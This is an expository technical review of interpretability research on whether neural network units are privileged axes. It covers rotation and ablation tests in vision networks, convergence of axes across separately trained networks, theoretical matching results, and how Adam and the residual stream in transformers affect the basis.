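The number of unique detectors fell as α grew, as expected if each detector depends mainly on one unit and fades as other units are mixed in. If matches were equally common in every direction, the count should have stayed level.

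### Two retraining tests that seem to conflict

Rotating the layer removed most of AlexNet's detectors, but the later layers could still use the rotated values. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places365 and froze it up to pool5, the step that shrinks each conv5 map by keeping only the highest value in each neighbourhood. They gave the three fully connected layers above it, fc6 to fc8, new random weights and retrained them, once on the original pool5 values and once on randomly rotated ones. The network's accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, 51.9% after retraining without the rotation, and 51.7% after retraining with it.

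Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, got what looks like the opposite result. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated and froze its first layer, and retrained everything above it. Then they did the same with the second layer, and so on up the network. The later layers could not make up for the rotations. Accuracy fell significantly, and fell further as more layers were rotated. It fell by a similar amount when the same layers were instead given random weights and never trained. Accuracy also fell significantly when they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, and deeper layers were again more sensitive. Freezing can't be the cause, because the original layers would still have supported 92% accuracy if they had been frozen without a rotation.

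The two tests applied the rotation at different points:

```
Zhou:   conv5 weights -> ReLU -> pool5 -> ROTATE -> fc6 weights
Brown:  layer weights -> ROTATE -> ReLU -> next weights
```

In AlexNet, the rotated values go straight into the weights of fc6, which can undo the rotation exactly, as in a network without a nonlinearity. Retraining should also reach such weights as easily as before. If the starting weights come from a single normal distribution, as is common, a rotated set is just as likely as the original. Each step of ordinary gradient descent also rotates with its input. Retraining on rotated values is therefore in effect the same experiment with a different random seed, and a gap of 0.2 percentage points between two single runs is not evidence that the rotation did damage.

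In the CIFAR-10 network, a ReLU comes between the rotation and the next weights. As the symmetry derivation showed, it can erase differences between inputs that no later layer can restore. The studies also differ in their data, their networks and the number of layers they rotated, and neither rotated the same layer on both sides of its ReLU. But algebraically, the next weights can correct the rotation perfectly in one case and not in the other, so the position of the rotation is enough to explain the difference. The retraining test by Godfrey and colleagues, in which the rotation also came before a ReLU, is consistent with this explanation.

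A trained layer does no better after a rotation than an untrained one because each rotated channel is a random mixture of all the layer's trained filters. Training had adapted the filters to the axes of the nonlinearity, but after the rotation each ReLU thresholds a mixture that training never prepared for thresholding. A network could still learn well with a fixed rotation in front of its ReLU if the weights before the rotation were also free to change, since they could absorb the inverse. Brown and colleagues kept those weights frozen, so their test measures how closely the trained weights fit the unit axes, not whether the units match human concepts. They also found that separately trained networks end up with different units, so a network may need a suitable basis but not a particular one.

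Together, the two tests suggest that the unit axes matter when a layer computes its features but not when the next layer uses them. AlexNet's fully connected layers performed about as well when rotation left conv5 with a fifth as many unique detectors. Those layers therefore don't need concept-aligned units, so the explanation for why such units exist has to come from how conv5 computes and learns.

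### Removing units and removing random directions

Accuracy after retraining shows whether a layer's information is intact, but not how it is distributed over the axes. Removing one axis at a time from a trained network can show this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did so in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They tested conv5 of AlexNet and layer4 of ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50; layer4 is the network's last group of convolutional layers. They ablated a unit by setting it to zero for every image, and a random direction by rotating the layer, setting one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotating back.

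One unit in an AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%, and the largest drop was 50%.

The damage to the worst-hit of 365 classes is bound to look large by chance, so these figures need a baseline, which random directions provide. Zhou, Sun and colleagues ranked units and random directions by the damage each did to its worst-hit class, and the units did considerably more damage in both networks. The units were also slightly more important for overall accuracy, but that gap was so small that the graph needed a scale a thousand times finer to show it.

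The comparison is fair in that both kinds of ablation remove the same amount of activation on average. Take an image for which only the bed unit is active, with a value of 10. Ablating that unit removes all 10, and ablating any other unit removes nothing. A typical random direction has a weight of 0.0625 on the bed unit, so its coordinate is 0.625. Ablating that direction removes a vector of length 0.625, which lowers the bed unit by only about 0.04. The squared lengths removed, summed over all 256 axes, total 100 in either basis, so units differ from random directions only in how concentrated the removal is.

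The result shows that evidence for particular classes is concentrated on the unit axes. If the evidence for a bedroom were spread evenly over conv5, removing a unit would damage the bedroom class no more than removing a random direction. This is evidence that the axes are special to the network, and it doesn't rely on Broden or the IoU cut-off. Like class selectivity, however, it concerns the network's output classes, not human concepts.

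### Principal components as a rival basis

All these tests compare units with random directions, which is a weak test of whether units are the best way to describe a layer. A random direction mixes all the layer's units, so almost any sensible choice of axes might do better. Principal components are an obvious alternative. The first component is the direction along which the layer's activations vary most from image to image, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. Together they are also a rotation of the unit basis, but one fitted to the data instead of drawn at random.

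Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020; journal version 2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared neurons and components in every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each neuron and each component, they chose points at increasing values along its axis and showed a row of the image patches whose activations lay closest to each point. The patches should change gradually from one end of the row to the other. Twenty-two participants saw each row twice, once in the right order and once shuffled, and had to pick the version with a coherent transition, so guessing would give 50%. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the gap was largest in conv2 and the first two fully connected layers.

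Dey and colleagues also found that 42 components account for 80% of the variance in the activations of the first fully connected layer. Capturing the same share with single neurons takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons, about two thirds of the layer. In most layers, ablating the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than ablating the highest-variance neurons. They conclude that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet because its representations are distributed over many neurons.

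Principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variance, so no other set of perpendicular axes can reach 80% with fewer than 42. The figure shows that this layer's neurons vary together, but it doesn't measure what either kind of axis represents, so it is weaker evidence against neurons than it appears. The ablation comparison has a similar problem, because removing a high-variance component takes away much more activation than removing one neuron. Removing a neuron and removing a random direction take away the same amount on average.

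The user study is harder to dismiss because it relied on what people could see. But it tested whether they could recognize an order, not whether a direction matched one concept. People would easily recognize the order along a direction that runs from plain surfaces to busy ones, although that direction would be a poor detector for any object. A sharply tuned unit, by contrast, may stay near zero for most images, leaving little gradual change to see.

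The way the study selected patches may also have favoured components. The squared distance between a patch's activation vector **a** and the point at value t on neuron i's axis is

|**a** − t**e**ᵢ|² = |**a**|² − 2taᵢ + t²

where **e**ᵢ is the direction of that neuron. Only the middle term depends on how strongly the patch activates the neuron. A single neuron contributes little of a layer's variance, so this term is often small compared with the differences in |**a**|² between patches. The search may then return patches with weak activations overall, whatever the value of t. For a high-variance component the middle term is much larger, and the patches really do change along the axis. A comparison based on each direction's own top images, or on IoU, would avoid this problem. The study also took activations before the nonlinearity, where ReLU has not yet acted along the unit axes.

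None of this shows that units are better than components, and other fitted directions have also beaten units, including the learned combinations of Fong and Vedaldi and the cluster centres of Klindt and colleagues. The objection concerns how best to explain a network, which requires comparing units with the best directions available, and AlexNet's neurons do poorly in that comparison. The rotation test compares units with random directions to find out whether anything singled out the unit axes. The 80% drop shows that something did, even if a better basis exists.

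### Evidence beyond AlexNet

Evidence from larger and newer networks is limited. The ablation test covered ResNet-18, and the rotation test by Godfrey and colleagues found a fall in ResNet-50 and an unexplained rise in ConvNeXt. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published count of concept detectors under rotation for a vision network released in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would require only a set of labelled images and a matrix multiplication, without retraining.

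A 2025 study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues offers indirect evidence, though the network is again ResNet-50. They trained linear probes for 148 objects from Broden on activations from one of the network's last blocks, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction separating images with a concept from images without it. When the probes were trained on activations from before the ReLU, their weights tended to follow a normal distribution, as those of a random direction do. On activations from after the ReLU, the weights closely followed a Laplace distribution, which has more weights near zero and more large ones. The largest tenth of the weights by magnitude accounts for about 44% of the sum of squared weights in a normal distribution and about 60% in a Laplace distribution.

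A random rotation would mix these weights and make their distribution look normal again, so the difference indicates that the unit axes stand out after the ReLU. They stand out much less than a one-concept-per-unit code would require, since 60% of the total is spread over a tenth of the weights. The distribution's shape may also come from the activations rather than the concepts. Such a probe builds its direction largely from the activation vectors of its training images, and many entries in those vectors are zero after a ReLU. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't treat the probe directions as the true directions of the concepts. They found that a different optimizer gave markedly different weights, and that probes rely heavily on things that tend to appear with an object. Probes trained to detect an object without any images of it still reached 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for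 ordinary probes.

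## Whether separately trained networks settle on the same axes

Rotating a layer tests whether its axes matter within one network. Training the same architecture twice, from different random starting weights, tests whether separate networks settle on similar axes. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, each run would end in its own random rotation, and the two networks' units would match no better than rotated axes would. If the units do match better, something common to both runs must have led them to similar axes. It could be the nonlinearity, the images or the task.

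This comparison only tests whether two units respond to the same images, so it needs no labels from Broden and no IoU threshold. For the same reason, it can't show that the shared units match human concepts. For example, networks trained on photographs reliably develop first-layer filters that detect edges at a particular orientation, but an edge at 45 degrees is not among the kinds of concept that Broden covers. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, plot the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Many of them detect such edges, but hardly any do after a random rotation. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, accordingly treat the claim that axes converge as independent of the claim that their content is interpretable.

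In an early comparison, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that networks learn some features in every run and others only in some runs. They also found groups of units that spanned similar low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, but along different axes. Later studies differ on how much of a layer the shared axes make up.

### Matching the units of two networks

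The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one network to correspond to unit 17 in another. To compare two layers of equal size, researchers show both networks the same images, compute the correlation between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. This average stays the same if the units are reordered or rescaled by positive factors, the two changes of coordinates that have the same effect whether applied before or after a ReLU. It can change if the axes are rotated.

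Khosla and Williams extend this to layers of different sizes with a method they call soft matching. Each of the Nₓ units in the first layer supplies a share of 1/Nₓ, each of the N_y units in the second receives 1/N_y, and a unit may split its share among several partners. The score is

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and unit j, Pᵢⱼ is the share that i sends to j, and the maximum is over all permitted ways of dividing the shares. For layers of equal size, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

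Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated units, and another has exact copies of both plus two units uncorrelated with either. Each unit in the small layer must distribute a weight of 1/2, but its copy can receive only 1/4. The remaining 1/4 goes to uncorrelated units, so the score is 2 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.5. If each unit in the small layer were instead matched to its best partner, the score would be 1. Under that simpler rule, a wide layer tends to score as similar to everything because it offers so many possible partners.

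Khosla and Williams then rotated one of two networks in small steps and recomputed the score at each step. For two copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, the score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both an early and a late layer. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG-16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They conclude that the networks converge on "similar (though obviously not identical) bases".

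In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) repeated the comparison on larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, they trained two networks from different starting weights and took each channel's value at the centre of its map. They then scored every convolutional layer before and after rotating one of the networks. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across layers.

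| Network | Unit basis | One network rotated |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation lowered the score in almost every layer, but by very different amounts. Kapoor and colleagues describe a drop of up to 202% in ResNet-18. That percentage must be relative to the rotated score, because a positive score that fell by more than 100% of its original value would be negative. In the layer with the largest drop, then, the unit basis scored about three times as high as the rotated basis. In one layer of ResNet-50, the difference was less than 3%.

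They also compared the networks by fitting the best possible rotation between them instead of pairing their units. The rotation scored higher than pairing and nearly as high as an unrestricted linear map. The distances and angles between a layer's activation vectors are therefore more similar across the two networks than the layer's axes are.

### Above chance and far from identical

Brown and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that networks do not converge to a unique basis. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks at increasing widths, up to 32 times the original. They too looked for the best one-to-one pairing of units, then averaged the correlation between paired units over all layers. At infinite width, two runs should end with the same units in a different order, because the randomness of the starting weights averages out. But the correlation stayed nearly constant,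 far below 1, across the widths they tested.

Earlier work had suggested that wide networks have matching units. If researchers reorder the units of one wide network to match another and then average the two sets of weights, the averaged network can work almost as well as the originals, with less than 2% additional error on CIFAR-10. Brown and colleagues found that the damage from averaging also shrinks with width when the units are left in their original order, and even when a trained network is averaged with a random one whose weights have the same overall size. Wide networks evidently tolerate noise in their weights better, so successful averaging overstates how similar their units are.

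Khosla and Williams compare the match between units with the match after a rotation, whereas Brown and colleagues compare it with a perfect match, so both conclusions can hold for the same pair of networks. In the table, no layer scores above 0.80, but rotation nearly always lowers the score. An average also doesn't show how the match is distributed across units. If a quarter of a layer's units had counterparts with a correlation of 0.9 and the rest had counterparts at 0.2, the average would be about 0.38, the same as if every unit matched at that level.

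Even the best rotation would not align two networks completely, so a perfect match may be too strict a standard. De Varda and colleagues, who study language models, instead compare the unit basis with the best rotation they can find. In language models, the unit basis scores only slightly higher than random rotations and far lower than the best one. They report, citing a 2026 study by Khosla and others, that the unit basis of convolutional vision networks comes much closer to the best.

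Brown and colleagues also found that, at every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks had a higher unit correlation than two trained ones. This result is harder to reconcile with convergence, and they take it as evidence against shared axes because training seems to make the units of different networks less similar.

Units in two untrained networks can be highly correlated without corresponding one to one. Suppose each unit's response is the sum of the image's overall contrast and an independent part with the same variance. Any unit in one network then has a correlation of 0.5 with any unit in the other, so the average is 0.5 however the units are paired. Now suppose that training replaces the shared response with distinct features, so that half the units have a counterpart with a correlation of 0.8 and the other half are uncorrelated with every unit in the other network. The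 average across the best pairing falls to 0.4, even though only the trained networks have units that correspond individually.

A better baseline would be the drop that rotation causes in untrained networks. With normally distributed starting weights, an untrained layer has no preferred axes before the nonlinearity, so rotation should not lower the score on average. After a ReLU, rotation can lower the score even when the networks have no corresponding units. In the contrast example, rotated axes would respond negatively to contrast about as often as positively, so their correlations with the other network would largely cancel and the average would fall from 0.5 to nearly zero. A drop under rotation is stronger evidence of shared axes if the score ignores the sign of each correlation and the drop is larger after training than before it.

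De Varda and colleagues meet both conditions, though only for language models. They match units by the absolute value of the correlation, choosing the pairs on one set of sentences and scoring them on another. Before training, the unit basis scored 0.003 higher than a rotated one on average, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the end of training the advantage was 0.014, so most of this small advantage came from training.

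For vision networks, the evidence on untrained baselines conflicts. Kapoor and colleagues found that untrained pairs scored lower than trained ones on all their measures, contrary to Brown and colleagues. Kapoor's group used larger networks, took only the central location of each channel, and looked at each layer separately instead of averaging over the whole network. Their use of ImageNet probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because they report that their results also hold on CIFAR-100. It is unclear which of the other differences is responsible.

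Brown and colleagues made the axes of two networks more alike by giving them the same early layers. They trained one network, copied and froze its first blocks, and retrained the rest from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks significantly raised the correlation between the networks' units, both in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Part of the rise may be automatic, since the frozen blocks match perfectly and the average seems to include them. But they also connected the lower layers of one ConvNeXt directly to the upper layers of the other, with no conversion in between, and this caused less error when the networks shared early blocks. A later layer's axes thus appear to depend partly on the axes of the layers before it.

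### Why a hard task might force the same axes

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, the units of two networks must match. The name refers to Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions.

The main theorem concerns two networks, A and B, and two adjacent layers. It assumes that the networks agree up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. For every image, the values before the nonlinearity satisfy

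z_B = T z_A + a

where T loses no information. The conclusion is much stronger, namely that individual units of B are rescaled copies of individual units of A. It applies only to axes that the network uses. With ReLU, a unit's axis is used if its value is above zero for some images and below zero for others, and the next layer gives the unit a non-zero weight. If the networks agree up to an affine map at both layers, every used axis of A has its own matching axis in B.

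The proof for ReLU relies on its kink at zero. If an image changes gradually so that a unit's value before the ReLU rises from negative to positive, the unit's output stays at zero and then starts to increase, and the values in the next layer change slope at that point. An affine map that loses no information can neither remove nor add such a change in slope. So if the next layers of A and B agree up to such a map, their slopes must change at the same images.

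Suppose network A has one unit for fur and one for wheels, each measured from its threshold, while network B has one unit for their sum and one for their difference. Before the nonlinearity, the networks agree up to an affine map. But A's next layer changes slope where fur or wheels crosses zero, and B's changes slope where the sum or difference does, so the two next layers can't agree. For them to agree, B's units would have to be zero for the same images as A's, which would make them rescaled copies of A's units.

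To turn this into a number, Yamins and Nayebi define m as the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss. If A reaches that loss and its layer has d units, then

share of A's axes with a match in B ≥ m/d

If m = 200 and d = 256, at least 200 of the 256 axes match, or 78%. If the layer has 512 units and m is still 200, the guaranteed share falls to 39%. The guaranteed number of matches doesn't change, but the additional units may be unused, and unused units don't have to match. The actual share can be higher than this minimum. If the wider network used 450 of its 512 units, all 450 would have to match, or 88%.

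If m stays the same, the guaranteed share in a network 32 times wider is only 1/32 as large, and a wide range of results would satisfy such a weak bound. The constant correlation that Brown and colleagues found across widths therefore neither supports nor contradicts the theorem. Yamins and Nayebi also use m to measure a task's difficulty, so it is true by definition that harder tasks force a layer to use more axes. The substantive result is that two networks must use the same axes.

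Real networks never agree exactly, so a second theorem allows for errors:

share of close matches ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the typical errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and ‖W‖ is the size of the weights that lead from the first layer to the second in B. The constant κ depends on how close a match has to be and on the set of networks considered. The proof shows that κ is positive but does not give its value. Without that value, we can't tell whether the errors for a real pair of networks are small enough for the bound to be useful or so large that it falls below zero.

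Both theorems assume affine agreement between the networks. Yamins and Nayebi explain this agreement with a third theorem, which assumes it only at the last layer and works backwards. Under the theorem's conditions, the layer before must have matching axes and therefore also agree up to an affine map. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn. The most important condition is that each layer is minimal, meaning it has no redundant units and each unit's contribution is distinguishable from those of the others. The argument also fails for some exceptional settings of the weights. These would have probability zero if weights were spread evenly over all possible settings, but training doesn't spread them evenly.

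When the last layers agree only approximately, the error can grow with each layer back from the output. If it doubles at every layer, the squared error in the bound grows by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 over five layers. For deep networks, the guarantee may therefore require almost perfect agreement at the output.

Nobody has established that real vision networks are minimal, and there are reasons to doubt it. Dey and colleagues found that a few dozen principal components capture most of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. This suggests considerable redundancy, although activity with little variance can still matter to the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because ResNets have few channels relative to the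 variety of images in ImageNet, and suggest measuring it by removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers. They leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training favours the exceptional weights. The guarantee of matching axes also doesn't cover the residual stream of transformers.

Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the agreement between networks appears in the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levels off. They attribute it mainly to the images and the architecture, not to the final solution of the task. This suggests that task difficulty is not the main cause of the observed agreement, though it doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe networks that have already solved the task.

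### Agreement before and after each nonlinearity

The best evidence that separately trained networks agree up to an affine map comes from Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They trained AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training images. They replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth function of similar shape, and added noise after it. The networks learned a contrastive, self-supervised task on images of 64 by 64 pixels, although Yamins and Nayebi describe them as trained to categorize ImageNet. Using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Thobani and colleagues fitted a linear map from one network's units to another's and tested it on held-out photographs.

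The linear map accurately predicted the other network's units before the softplus at every layer, but its predictions after the softplus were only moderately accurate, especially in the middle layers. Agreement thus falls after each softplus and recovers before the next, a pattern that Thobani and colleagues call zippering.

A linear map that mixes units no longer works once a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, as the example of rotation and ReLU showed. Thobani and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the softplus in the first network, applying a linear map, and reapplying the softplus. This predicted the second network's units much better than a linear map alone, and nearly as well as a seven-layer network that could learn almost any relation between the two. The disagreement after the softplus therefore comes mostly from the softplus and doesn't mean that the networks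 represent different things.

Yamins and Nayebi point out that, to restore agreement between the networks, the next layer's weights must suppress the parts of the activations that differ and keep the parts that the networks share. The weights can't restore agreement by adding information, because they only form weighted sums.

The drop after each nonlinearity also shows that the axes do not match completely. If every unit in one network had an exact counterpart in the other, the softplus would turn equal inputs into equal outputs, and the agreement would survive. The drop supports Yamins and Nayebi's interpretation that each layer combines shared axes with axes specific to one training run. It is weaker evidence for their claim that the networks use their nonlinearities. They argue that perfect agreement after the nonlinearities would make them irrelevant, but by their own definition, two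 networks with fully matched axes would agree perfectly after the nonlinearity even if they used every unit.

Thobani and colleagues used several mappings to predict one network from another, and soft matching, which allows almost no mixing of units, was the least accurate. They suspect the right mapping lies between soft matching and an unrestricted linear map, and mixes units only within certain subspaces. *Convergent Learning* had described much the same arrangement ten years earlier, in which networks share subspaces but have different axes inside them.

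### Shared features and nameable features

The theorems don't require a matched axis to have a meaning people would recognize. If a polysemantic unit in network A responds to both cats and cars, and the task uses it, the theorem requires a unit in network B that responds to the same mixture. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units don't seem semantically meaningful, and they present their method's ability to compare units without labels as an advantage.

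Features that many networks share tend to be easier to name. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed how similar its second-to-last layer made every pair of images, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every image a weight of zero or more. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Raters looked at the 64 images with the largest weights on a dimension and judged what the images had in common. The raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% reflected an object or another semantic concept, alone or together with visual appearance.

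These dimensions, however, come from distances between activation vectors rather than from individual units, and a rotation leaves those distances unchanged. Mahner and colleagues chose this approach because individual neurons have no standard correspondence across models. Their results link shared features to human concepts, but randomly rotating the layer they studied in all 162 models would not change those results.

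## Vision transformer layers with no elementwise nonlinearity

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks, where an elementwise nonlinearity acts on nearly every layer. A vision transformer passes its results from one block to the next without such a nonlinearity. If the units in those results still differ from random directions, something other than an elementwise nonlinearity must be able to distinguish the axes from other directions.

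### Where the nonlinearity sits

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. In ViT-B, a common mid-sized version, the vector has 768 channels and passes through 12 blocks. Each block adds to it twice:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + W₂φ(W₁Norm(x))

The running sum x is the residual stream. Norm rescales the vector before each step. Attention exchanges information between patches, while the second step, the MLP, processes each patch separately. W₁ turns the 768 values into 3,072, φ acts on each one individually, and W₂ turns the results back into 768 values. The function φ is usually GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

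The symmetry argument therefore predicts special axes for the 3,072 hidden units of the MLP, but not for the 768 channels of the residual stream. To rotate the stream, replace W₂ with QW₂ and W₁ with W₁Qᵀ, and change the attention weights in the same way. Leaving out Norm, the MLP step becomes

Qx + QW₂φ(W₁QᵀQx) = Q(x + W₂φ(W₁x))

The residual stream can be rotated without changing the values that the hidden units receive. Elhage and colleagues did this to a trained language model in their 2023 study of the residual stream, using a version of normalization that treats all rotations alike. The loss changed by much less than it varies between two training runs with different random seeds.

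Attention contains a nonlinearity too, but it doesn't act on channels one at a time. Each attention head compares two patches by taking the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves every dot product unchanged, so the channels inside a head have no special axes either.

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems about separately trained networks give the same division. Under their conditions, the hidden units of the MLPs must match, and so must the attention heads, up to changes of coordinates inside each head. The residual streams need only agree up to an affine map, so their native coordinates have no special status. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues, whose tests paired coordinates of the residual stream, found no shared axes in vision transformers. They expect similar tests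 to succeed on other parts of the block, based on the theorems rather than on measurements.

Attempts to align two vision transformers are consistent with this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) maps one small network into the coordinates of another, trained separately, and then interpolates between their weights. When the mapping could rotate the residual stream, the interpolated networks had no extra loss on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They did worse when the mapping could only permute the stream's channels. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) compares two families of self-supervised vision transformers, DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, and also finds a better match when it allows a rotation.

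These results show that the streams differ by more than the order of their channels. The channels could still be better than random directions, since a fitted rotation also beat one-to-one pairing in convolutional networks, where the axes are special. Testing this requires comparing the native coordinates with randomly rotated ones.

### Specialized units in one person's brain data

Robinson and Bonner (2025) made such a comparison in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, and their result contradicts the prediction for the residual stream. They used functional MRI recordings of one person looking at photographs of natural scenes. These recordings measure the response of each voxel, a small volume of the brain, which a regression can predict from a network layer's activations.

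Rotating the activations doesn't change how well an ordinary regression of this kind predicts, so Robinson and Bonner added a second step. They ranked the layer's units by the size of their regression weights, kept a top percentage, fitted a new regression to those units, and scored its predictions on held-out data. They repeated this for a range of percentages, for ten random rotations of the layer, and for its principal components.

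Suppose a voxel's response follows one unit out of 768, and all the units vary independently and by the same amount. Keeping the best eight units, about 1% of the layer, loses no accuracy, because that unit is among them. After a random rotation, the best eight axes hold about 9% of the squared weights, and their prediction correlates with the response at about 0.30. If the original units predict better than rotated axes, the information that predicts brain activity must be concentrated in relatively few units.

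Robinson and Bonner scored each network by dividing the units' advantage over random axes by the principal components' advantage over random axes. A score of 0 means that the units do no better than random axes, and 1 means that they do as well as the components. The networks included AlexNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two versions of ViT-B, and only some showed specialization. In some of the transformers, the units did as well as the principal components, although no nonlinearity acts on the layer's output.

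The training method also mattered. Among transformers with the same architecture, self-supervised training and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, produced more specialized units than supervised training on ImageNet. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) reports a related pattern in four vision transformers, where more supervision was associated with less semantic structure, but it examines concepts in the activation space as a whole rather than in single units.

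Robinson and Bonner's report is a two-page conference abstract with limited evidence. The error bars show variation across random rotations, not across people or training runs. The score measures how well units predict brain activity, not how well they match named concepts. A unit that follows an image's overall contrast could predict many voxels without detecting any object.

Units could also match principal components simply because a few units vary far more than the rest. The leading components would then lie close to those units' axes, whatever the units represent. The abstract doesn't report how variance is distributed over the units, so this explanation remains possible.

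If the effect is real, familiar explanations for specialized neurons don't explain it. In another conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across individual brains and across convolutional networks. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. This efficiency may matter to a brain, but ordinary vision transformer training doesn't reward it. Robinson and Bonner point instead to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

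### How Adam singles out axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its gradient, and v, the average of its squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

−ηm/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, after the standard correction for averages that start at zero, m is the gradient and v is its square. Every weight with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly η, however large or small the gradient is.

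If two weights have the gradient (1, 0), Adam moves only the first, by the learning rate η. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Adam moves both weights by η, a step of length 1.41η. Gradient descent takes a step of length η in both cases. With 768 weights, Adam's step is about 28 times as long when the gradient is spread evenly over all of them as when a gradient of the same length lies on one axis.

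The step's direction can also change. If we ignore the minus sign, Adam turns the gradient (1, 0.1), which points almost along the first axis, into the step (η, η). If Adam works in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, its step is (1.41η, 0) after we rotate it back.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to Adam squaring each gradient entry, since squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates leave Adam's behaviour unchanged, and the same is true of elementwise tanh.

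Adam acts on weights, but it can affect the axes of the residual stream because each row of W₂ writes to one channel. Rotating the stream mixes these rows, which changes the gradient entries that Adam squares and averages. Training with Adam thus gives the residual stream a privileged basis, even though the architecture doesn't.

Singh tested whether this matters in practice by training pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had the queries and keys of each head rotated. After a single Adam step, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of two networks that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. The rotation does not affect the products of the query and key weights, yet by the end of training these products were 56% apart. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses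 one shared scale for all weights, the pairs differed by no more than the perturbed networks did.

So the coordinates Adam uses can change what a network learns. But the test covers arithmetic and the inside of attention heads, not images or the residual stream, and it doesn't show that anything lines up with the axes. The two-weight example doesn't explain alignment either, since Adam takes its longest steps along diagonals.

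### Outlier channels in language models

Evidence that values concentrate on the axes comes mainly from language models. Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream had 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these channels reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in a test batch. If features had random directions, each would contribute only about 3% of its magnitude to any one channel, and such outliers should not appear.

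Measuring the kurtosis of each activation vector's values avoids depending on one cut-off. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when a few values are extreme. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. Every block rotated what it read from the stream and reversed the rotation when it wrote its result back. The stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, and the extreme values appeared instead in the coordinates of the blocks' weights. When every read and write used a different rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished there too. All these models trained about as well as the original, so the outliers seem to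 be an unnecessary side effect of training.

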